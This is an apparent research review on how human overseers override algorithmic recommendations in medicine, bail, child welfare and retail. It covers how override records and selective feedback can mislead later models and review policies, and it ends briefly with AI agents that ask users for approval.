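Overriding well also requires an overseer to know how good her own judgement is. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people predicted strangers' incomes. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then another 40 alone. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed there when they worked alone again. Telling participants after each prediction whether it was correct weakened the effect. A doctor who works for months with a very confident machine might therefore become surer of herself without becoming more accurate, and then override it for bad reasons.

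Late feedback creates a different difficulty because many decisions may have contributed to one result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 people playing a naval battle game. Over seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for each, and saw their final score only at the end. The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived.

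After a bad game, players who had been attacking early often attacked later in the next one while keeping the same defence. They had noticed that something was wrong but blamed the timing of their attack, which mattered less, so they kept following the bad advice about defence. Parakh and Feigh attribute this to the delay in feedback, but every player's feedback was delayed, so the experiment can't show that quicker scores would have prevented it. The game was also complicated, and with 26 players the results are only suggestive.

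### How much of the loop the experiments contain

In practice, an overseer's overrides help determine which outcomes she sees. Most experiments on machine advice leave this out, because the experimenter decides in advance who will see the answers, and participants see the same ones whatever they choose.

| Experiment | Effect of participants' choices on their feedback | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* | In some experiments, the decision determined whether the outcome appeared | No |
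| Esponda and Vespa | Choices determined which data participants saw | No |
| *What You See Is All There Is* | The first stated belief determined which later clues appeared | No |
| Jones and colleagues | None; the experimenters showed or withheld every answer | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | None; the experimenters provided or withheld feedback | Yes |
| Parakh and Feigh | Choices affected the score, which all players saw late | Yes |

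Among the experiments with AI advice, the naval game comes closest to withholding feedback when people overrule the machine, because players never found out how a game would have gone if they had followed the advisers they overruled. But they always received a score, whereas a doctor who cancels a biopsy gets no result.

The laboratory evidence for self-confirming oversight therefore comes in two parts. When people's choices determine which evidence they see, they mostly fail to correct for that selection. People also mostly fail to learn how good a machine's advice is when they get no feedback on it. It would be surprising if combining these conditions made people better at either task. How much worse it makes them is unknown, but a fairly simple experiment could measure it. Two groups would review the same recommendations, with one seeing every outcome and the other seeing only the outcomes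 of the cases it approved.

### Fewer errors, fewer checks

People check a machine less when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people in a flight simulator monitored an automated engine system while doing two other tasks. They missed far more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did well when monitoring was their only task, so divided attention seems to be part of the explanation.

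When a reviewer checks fewer of a machine's recommendations, she finds fewer errors, which seems to justify checking even fewer. Suppose 1 in 100 recommendations is wrong. If she checks all 1,000 recommendations in a month, she finds about 10 errors. If she checks 100 of them, she finds about one and should multiply by ten to estimate the total. But if she ignores the fact that she checked only a tenth of the recommendations, she will think the machine makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and check even fewer next month.

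Suppose she ends up checking 10 cases a month, and an update makes the machine five times worse, so it is wrong in 1 case out of 20. Each month she has a 60% chance of finding no errors. Her false belief isn't strictly self-confirming, because she will find an error eventually. But the less she checks, the longer this takes, and the machine makes about 50 mistakes a month in the meantime.

Checking less can be reasonable. If each check takes a few minutes and only one in 100 finds anything, she may have better uses for her time. But she needs some checks to learn whether the machine is still as good as it was when she cut back. Trust can build quickly. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, four correct answers were enough to make most of the students accept a false one.

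### Losing the skill to disagree

An overseer who relies on a machine gets less practice doing the task herself. If her skill declines, she will catch fewer of the machine's mistakes even when she checks. Her agreement with the machine also becomes a worse measure of its quality, as the arithmetic above shows.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The researchers suggested that the doctors had come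 to depend on the system.

The study calls for caution because it compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Lost skill alone wouldn't readily explain that, since the AI should have compensated for at least some of the loss.

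Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised on thousands of patients. They may instead have become less attentive when the highlighting was off, which is closer to complacency and easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI and measure how well all of them perform without it before and after the trial. Until then, loss of skill is a credible risk, but the direct evidence for it is weak.

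### When people give up on an algorithm

In other experiments, people trusted machines too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In five studies, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts and others didn't. All of them then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person, because its mistakes put them off more than its overall record reassured them.

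In an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1986), people picked out honours students from their grades, with the help of a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. The instructions for one group warned that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most people still went against the rule at times, and they scored lower than if they had followed it. They went against it more often when they received feedback, presumably because each time the rule failed, they thought they could do better.

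So outcome feedback alone doesn't solve the problem. It helped the students in the chatbot experiments stop following a source that was always wrong, but that is easy to learn. It is much harder to learn to keep following a source that is wrong 30% of the time when one's own judgement is wrong more often. The overseer has to compare two error rates, and she may be counting only one of them.

Aversion to automated advice may not always come from a dislike of machines. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record but only 55% after being wrong half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. Mistakes reduced GPT-5's influence much more, even though people had not been told it was a machine. This may be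 because people trusted it more when it had made no mistakes.

Aversion and complacency arise under different conditions. People are likely to abandon a machine when its mistakes are frequent and visible and they can easily do the job themselves. They are likely to stop checking it when its mistakes are rare or hidden and they have other work to do. If they see no outcomes at all, they have little reason to change their initial level of trust, which was high for the students with the chatbot. If doctors at a hospital mistrust a new system at first, their mistrust could persist in the same way.

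The same overseer may distrust some of a machine's decisions and accept others without question. A doctor sees a biopsy system's false alarms much sooner than its missed cancers, so she could easily come to distrust its flags and stop questioning its all-clears, where mistakes are more dangerous. For the same reason, a loan officer is likely to become suspicious of a machine's approvals and complacent about its refusals.

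## What records of real overrides show

An override rate is hard to interpret because it combines three quantities. Let e be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that overseers catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule. Then:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose overseers overrule 60 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, a rate of 6%. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the overseers might catch all 20 errors but also overrule 40 of the 980 correct recommendations (about 4%), which would double the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 40. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, they might catch 60 of the 200 errors (30%) and overrule no correct recommendations, which would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 140.

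Overseers can have corrected at most the share of recommendations they overruled. If they overrule 6% and an outside check shows that the machine is wrong 20% of the time, at least 14% of the final decisions are wrong. Learning more requires finding out how the overruled cases turned out.

### Patients who got the drug anyway

Wong and colleagues studied overrides of drug alerts in six intensive care units at one hospital, and Poly and colleagues include the study in their review. Clinicians could override an alert as they signed an order, and they overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists then examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 82% of them appropriate.

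The override rate was a poor guide to whether overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode 97% of kidney-related alerts, but many of these concerned routine doses of potassium or magnesium that the researchers considered clinically insignificant. They overrode only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but the pharmacists judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined inappropriate. A high override rate for one person is also hard to interpret. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and reviewers judged most of those overrides appropriate.

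Wong and colleagues also checked for harm. In 1,636 of the overrides, the patient got the drug, and reviewers searched those patients' charts without knowing what the pharmacists had decided. They found 56 injuries that the drug had possibly or definitely caused, 4 of them definitely. The injury rate was six times as high after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones, but appropriate overrides were so much more common that the published rates imply about 43 of the 56 injuries followed them. Preventing every inappropriate override would therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the recorded injuries.

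The search for harm ended when the patient left hospital, so it could miss harm that develops slowly. For example, simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can damage muscle, but this usually takes longer than a stay in intensive care. The amount of harm found also depends on the search method. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts, which identified just 7 adverse drug events. Differences in method and in what counted as harm probably explain much of the gap. A busy doctor who doesn't search the charts is likely to notice even less harm.

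### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Bail is harder to study, because no record shows what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as past arrests, and recommended detention for the 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The court's records show whether released defendants missed a hearing or had a new arrest, either of which the researchers call misconduct.

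A judge might override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks it has misjudged who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues isolate her skill at judging risk by comparing her with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about strictness would release the same people and get the same result.

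The difficulty is that she detained some of the people in the algorithm's 80%. The researchers address this by using the other judges. Judges work rotating shifts, so defendants who arrive at similar times are assigned to judges almost at random. All the judges therefore see a similar mix of people, but some release far more than others do.

Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see 12% of those they release commit misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 13% do so. A line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people most judges would detain. The researchers fit such a line to all 62 judges and repeat this for a range of scores, which gives the algorithm's expected result at every judge's release rate. The lines don't have to extend far, because many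 judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, overriding raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

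Without the comparison between judges, the share doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether every detained defendant is assumed to have behaved well or badly if released. The researchers also tried extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge and making the most favourable assumption about everyone beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse, so the result doesn't depend much on how the line is extended past the most lenient judge.

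The estimates also suggest that judges were detaining the wrong people. Misconduct was 15.9% among the defendants they released, but the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Because judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a rate of only about 9% among those they detained. That figure is very imprecise, because a one-point error in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would also have increased total misconduct, even though the rate would have fallen.

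Other legitimate aims probably don't explain the decisions that look bad by this measure. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A larger limitation is that nobody randomised whether judges saw the algorithm, whereas Imai and colleagues did so in a pretrial experiment elsewhere. The study therefore shows how judges with the algorithm compare with the algorithm alone, but not how they would have done without it.

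### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. The two groups seem to differ in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's data. The better judges were more accurate than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they drew on something useful outside those data. The worse judges were less accurate than the model of theirs, so whatever else they considered made their decisions less accurate.

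Most of that extra information was in the report that every judge received. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race.

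The worse judges also reacted more to dramatic events. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. The event provided little information about those other defendants, and detaining more of them produced no detectable fall in misconduct among the people released. No comparable event could push judges toward releasing more people, because jailing someone who would have been harmless doesn't make news.

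### Who takes the blame

This asymmetry can affect overrides even when a judge's beliefs are accurate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a judge who wants to avoid blame. Releasing someone looks like a mistake if that person then commits a crime, but nobody can check whether detaining someone was necessary. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it, so she may follow it without thinking the defendant any safer.

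In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended bail without a money payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to risk levels, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk". Albright compared cases just below the cutoff for high risk with cases just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation increased the use of bail without payment by 30–40% for cases near the cutoff. It also affected decisions about people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, for whom the risk level could hardly have given the judge new information.

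The study is good evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but weaker evidence about blame, which it didn't measure. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought it reflected what the legislature wanted, or because giving a reason for overriding it was a small nuisance.

Kentucky also shows how much an override rate depends on the cutoff. The law recommended bail without payment in 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. If they had kept making the same decisions, at least 58 of every 100 cases would have counted as overrides, with no change in what judges thought of the defendants or the risk scores. With a stricter cutoff, many of the same decisions would have counted as agreement.

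### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In the bail study, the researchers had to estimate how good the algorithm was. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses rarer evidence from cases in which a software fault made the tool display the wrong score. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the tool estimates that the risk of the authorities having to remove a child from home is high enough, it labels the investigation mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

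For a time, the tool wrongly read some families' records as zeros. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all calls the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. So they followed most of the mistaken labels, but overrode them more often than mandatory labels overall, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

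They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Below the highest scores, their decisions showed no such clear pattern when the displayed score was too high.

The county has results only for the calls that staff investigated, and those results support the staff's decisions. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and to 15% of the others. For the declined calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues have only the recalculated score. In this study, a mistaken label is one that differs from what a properly working model would have produced, and even that model could have been wrong about the child.

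The fault was also fairly easy for people to catch. Staff had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always worked with a score on the screen, might not have looked. The scores that were too low probably belonged to families with long records, since a family with no history has nothing for the software to misread as zero. A long record would stand out to anyone who opened the file.

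### Experiments that blocked overrides

Businesses can measure the effect of overrides by blocking some at random and comparing the results with cases where people could change the machine's decision. This works for prices and stock because a company can measure profit either way.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, uses software to set its prices. Managers who specialise in one part of the range can replace the software's discount with a bigger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked these changes for some products without telling the managers who proposed them. Before each experiment, the company's software estimated how every proposed discount would affect the profit margin, compared with the software's price.

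The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, it included only the half of the managers' changes that the software predicted would do worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because the baseline profit was small.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and included both good and bad overrides. Among products that managers had tried to discount, blocking the discounts reduced revenue by 38% but had no clear effect on profit overall. Blocking the half of the overrides that the software ranked higher reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though that increase could be chance.

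Huelden and colleagues suggest that managers know about fashion trends that aren't in the software's data, but also apply the same discount in every country, while the software would adjust it to local demand. However, the experiments may make the managers look somewhat worse than they are, because two weeks is a short test. A discount may earn less in that time but clear stock that the company would otherwise have to sell even more cheaply at the end of the season.

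Two experiments on spare parts gave opposite results. In one, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants at a car-parts retailer could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones.

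In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change only the sales forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide how much to stock. This increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. People may do more good by correcting an algorithm's inputs than by replacing its decision. The two experiments can't establish this, because they also differed in other ways and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

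The second experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, almost all of the net gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most, while the merchants' changes reduced profit for some products that earned less. Among established products, merchants changed the forecast almost as often for low-earning items (79%) as for high-earning ones (82%), but their changes improved profit only for the high earners.

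The appendix also explains why a merchant can know something useful and still make a forecast worse. Ignoring any constant bias, a merchant's adjustments affect the forecast's errors like this:

change in error variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the machine's errors

The first term is always positive, because every adjustment adds some variation. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The forecast improves only if this correction outweighs the added variation. In the experiment, the terms were 2,361 and 2 × (−2,065), so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,768. If the covariance had been half as large, the adjustments would have increased the variance by about 296, even though the merchants would still have been right more often than not.

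### When private information helped

The table compares the settings by what remained hidden and by when overriding the machine paid off.

| Setting | Hidden outcome | How researchers dealt with it | Overrides that did well | Overrides that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts in intensive care | What a cancelled drug would have done | They studied only overrides | Dismissing irrelevant kidney alerts | Dismissing alerts about older patients |
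| Bail | What detained defendants would have done | They estimated it from more lenient judges | Those of about 10% of judges | Those of about 90% of judges |
| Child-welfare hotline | What happened to children in calls that staff declined | They used corrected scores as a yardstick | Investigating calls with scores that were too low | Unknown for declined calls |
| Fashion prices | Profit at the software's price | They blocked overrides at random | Discounts that the software ranked higher | Discounts that it ranked lower |
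| Car parts | Profit from the machine's own choice | They varied who could override | Growing products | Mature and declining products |

When overrides helped, people often had information that the machine lacked for an obvious reason. A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant may know more about it than the software can learn from the data. The hotline's software had misread records that staff could open for themselves. The bail algorithm had no input for whether someone needed addiction treatment.

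But having more information wasn't enough. The worse judges had the same reports as the better ones but relied on details that predicted little. Zalando's managers may well have been right about a trend and still have lost money by applying the same discount everywhere. The alert about older patients differed because its recommendation was usually right, so private knowledge could add little.

Seeing every outcome doesn't guarantee good overrides either. When someone adjusts a sales forecast, the original stays on file, and actual sales show which version was closer. Demand forecasters therefore get the feedback that bail judges don't. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to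 make it worse, while lowering one usually helped. Hidden outcomes can't explain why these forecasters don't do better, so they may not fully explain the judges' performance either.

### Following the same overseers over time

None of these studies shows directly that beliefs and overrides reinforce each other. To show that, researchers would have to ask the same overseers repeatedly how accurate they think the machine is, and record which cases they overrule and which outcomes they see. They would also need to learn the hidden outcomes to establish that the overseers' belief was false. The bail study comes close to recovering the hidden outcomes but has no repeated measure of beliefs. The Zalando experiments did recover them, but each lasted only about two weeks, and managers didn't know about the experiments, so they couldn't learn from the results.

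The bail study follows the same judges for longer. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, for the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in both. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second. So most of the gap persisted over a period of up to three and a half years. Self-confirming oversight would produce this pattern, but so would judges who saw the evidence and ignored it, or who lacked the skill to do better.

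Judges may not learn even the outcomes that courts record. When someone on release commits a serious crime, the new case generally goes to a different judge, so the judge who released him could go for years without learning how her releases turned out, let alone her detentions.

After violent arrests, judges who see the failure detain more people and so see fewer outcomes of release. This looks like the start of a self-reinforcing process, but release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the process stopped. At the hotline, staff investigated a larger share of the highest-risk calls in the month the tool arrived, and the share stayed higher until the data end in December 2017. This combined figure gives no sign that staff as a whole came to ignore the tool, though some could have trusted it more each month while others trusted it less.

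Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, examine what experts do with the next period's forecast after a big loss, meaning an adjustment that makes the error more than twice as large as the original forecast's. The records come from a company where experts adjust statistical forecasts of demand for pharmaceutical products. A study of self-confirming oversight would need to follow successive decisions in this way, but these experts can see afterwards that the original forecast was more accurate than their adjustment.

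## How override records shape the next model and the next review rule

A lender's developers can train the next scoring model on a year of override records, and its managers can use the same records to decide how many applications people should still review. Either use can preserve a reviewer's false belief long after the reviewer has left.

### Three ways to label old cases

To retrain a model, developers need a label for each past case, meaning the answer the model should have given. They can use the observed outcome when there is one, copy the overseer's decision, or treat each override as a sign that the model was wrong.

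Observed outcomes can mislead the new model, even though they look like the safest data to train it on. Take the lender whose reviewers refused 100 of the software's 600 approvals, and suppose that 40 of those 100 would have defaulted because they had court judgments that the software doesn't record. The new model learns from the 500 approvals that the reviewers let through, 6% of which defaulted, so it predicts about 6% for all 600. The true rate is 70 in 600, or nearly 12%. The error stays hidden while reviewers keep refusing the people with judgments. If the lender trusts the new model and dismisses the reviewers, it makes all 600 loans, and a profit of $20,000 on this group becomes a loss of $10,000.

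A model trained this way can also correct only some of its mistakes. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) describes software that shows people only the items it predicts they will find relevant. Their responses can reveal that one of those items is irrelevant, but not that an item the software held back was relevant. Training only on selected cases is common even where it defeats the purpose of the model. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would do on ECMO. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, though the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should get it.

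Training the new model on the overseer's decisions gives every case a label, but some of those labels repeat her errors. The doctor who overrode 100 biopsy recommendations would supply 100 labels of "no cancer", 15 of them wrong, and the new model would learn to clear scans like these. Her override rate would fall from 50% to almost nothing, which the hospital could easily mistake for progress. The old system's flags were the only sign in her files that those patients might have cancer, and the new system would no longer flag similar patients.

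When the recommendation is yes or no, treating an override as a machine error gives the same labels as treating the person's decision as correct. The two approaches differ when developers use overrides to adjust a risk score or to decide which alerts to switch off, because people also override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A developer who treated the Kentucky judges' overrides of the new bail recommendations as machine errors would have changed risk scores that the judges had never disputed.

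Agreement is misleading too. If a machine makes 200 errors and overseers catch 60, the other 140 enter the training data as correct answers.

### Learning where experts agree

In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using outcomes where they exist and experts' decisions only where experts almost always decide the same way. Their method starts with a model that uses the recorded facts of each case to estimate the probability that an expert would choose the action that reveals the outcome. If the probability is below 5%, the case joins the training data with the experts' judgement as its label. Reweighting fails for such cases because too few of them have observed outcomes, but developers can still reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

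The researchers tested the method on records of calls to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline from 2010 to 2014. The outcome to predict was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Adding the experts' decisions made no difference to overall accuracy, because staff declined few kinds of call consistently enough to meet the 5% rule. The method did much better on altered data in which the researchers had made the experts' confident refusals correct. That test shows what the method can do when its central assumption holds, but not how often real experts are right when they agree.

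In their 2021 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested what happens when the experts share a bias. They used real measurements from emergency patients and simulated 20 experts deciding which patients should get priority. The table compares a model trained only on outcomes with one that also learned from the experts' consistent decisions.

| Simulated bias | AUC, outcomes only | AUC, consistent decisions added |
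|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

A strong bias does little damage as long as experts still disagree somewhat, because their decisions then fail the consistency test and the method uses outcomes instead. If every expert always acts on the bias, their decisions pass the test and the model learns the bias.

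Now suppose every doctor at the hospital believes the biopsy system reacts to harmless shadows. None of them orders a biopsy for the 100 patients, so the method labels all 100 as healthy, including the 15 with cancer. The method relies on the doctors most in cases where no biopsy result could have contradicted them.

Because the records alone can't expose a shared bias, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the added decisions change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points under the unanimous bias and by 10 to 21 points under the milder ones. Such a shift is a useful warning sign, but a real difference between the groups could also cause it. The check also depends on someone thinking to compare the right groups. A hospital might compare women with men, but it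 is unlikely to compare patients with and without a certain kind of shadow on their scans.

### Retraining on outcomes that the old model changed

Even complete outcome data can mislead the next model if people acted on the last model's scores. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of an illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose score is above 30%. The first model gives these patients a score of 50%, so doctors treat them, and 10% fall ill. The hospital retrains the model on these results, and the score drops to 10%. Doctors then stop treating the group, and half of them fall ill. After the next retraining, the score returns to 50%. Each score matches the data used to train that model, but every second round of patients goes without effective treatment.

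Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this process in general. They call it naive updating, and write each new score as a function of the last:

next score = h(current score)

Here h(score) is the patient's risk after doctors have acted on that score. A higher score leads to more treatment, so h falls as the score rises, and exactly one score equals the risk that results from it. If doctors respond weakly enough, successive scores settle at that value. If each extra point on the score near that value lowers the resulting risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values.

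A score that settles isn't necessarily good for patients either. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient with the same two risks, 50% untreated and 10% treated, whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score can settle at 30%, which prompts partial treatment that leaves the patient with a 30% risk. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient is worse off than under full treatment.

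Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting the model can produce scores that look worse on the new records, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. Their idealised analysis assumes that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way and that developers train only on the latest round of data. Patterns in real hospitals would be messier, and a doctor who remembered why the group used to get treatment could override the second model.

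The swings occur when predictions are self-defeating. When predictions are self-fulfilling, retraining tends to entrench the error, as in the intensive-care example by Balcarcel and colleagues. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows a similar drift in a simulation where favourable decisions made a good outcome more likely and unfavourable ones made it less likely. The model began with no bias, but after about 10,000 steps of retraining its error settled at around 0.2 in one group's favour and 0.2 against the other.

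Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated the size of the problem with data from 130,000 real intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They simulated how clinicians would use the models, varying how often clinicians followed a model and how well the resulting treatment worked, and fixed each model's sensitivity at 90%.

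A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, so it raised more false alarms when catching the same share of deaths. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid traces such problems to medical records that contain altered outcomes. For example, a patient saved by treatment is recorded as someone who had alarming measurements and survived.

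Using one model can make a later one perform worse. When the simulated hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury, a new model for predicting death had 8% to 15% less specificity. Even if its developers made no mistakes, they could have trained it on outcomes that another team's model had altered. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every setting. They recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A log of overrides is part of that record, but developers also need to know when people agreed with the model because it had changed their decision.

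Later work has concentrated on collecting cleaner data. Liley and colleagues suggested withholding the score for a random group of patients and training the next model on their data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large this group should be. Under their assumptions, the total cost grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has only four times the cost. If a hospital keeps using a score with a lasting bias, the cost grows in proportion to the population. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding the score can therefore be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to a small group. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) offers a way to evaluate models that developers keep updating, if the updates are infrequent or gradual.

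### When fewer recorded errors lead to less review

Override records can mislead managers even when no model is retrained on them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong. People review every decision and catch 30% of the errors, so the monthly report shows 30 errors, or 3% of decisions. Company policy allows less review if recorded errors stay below 5%, so the managers cut review to a random half of the decisions. The next report shows 15 errors, or 1.5%, and the managers conclude that the system has improved. But it still gets 100 decisions wrong, and 85 of them now go uncorrected, up from 70.

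The report depends on three quantities, of which the managers know only one:

recorded errors = system's error rate × share of decisions reviewed × share of errors that reviewers catch

The table follows the policy further, with the system's error rate fixed at 10%.

| Decisions reviewed | Recorded errors | Errors that stand | System error rate that would breach the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 7% | 16.7% |
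| Half | 1.5% | 8.5% | 33.3% |
| A quarter | 0.75% | 9.25% | 66.7% |
| None | 0% | 10% | No error rate would |

Each cut in review makes the next cut easier to justify and the limit harder to exceed. If review is halved, the system's error rate could triple to 30% and the report would still show only 4.5%.

The policy also cuts review fastest where reviewers are least attentive. If the reviewers had caught 60% of errors at the start, the first report would have shown a 6% override rate, and the managers would have kept full review. Real reports are even harder to interpret because they also count correct recommendations that people overruled.

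Dividing recorded errors by the number of decisions reviewed solves part of the problem. The rate is then 30 in 1,000 before the cut and 15 in 500 after it, so the managers can see that nothing has improved. But they will still think the system errs 3% of the time when the true rate is 10%. To correct that, they need to know how many errors the reviewers miss.

Less review is sometimes reasonable. Reviewers with half the caseload might pay more attention and catch 60% of the errors they see. The company would then correct just as many errors with half the work. The report would still show 3%, though, and managers who expected the figure to fall could find this disappointing.

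### AI agents that ask for approval

The same question now arises with AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many ask the user to approve an action before taking it. A refusal is an override, and the user's answer can become training data.

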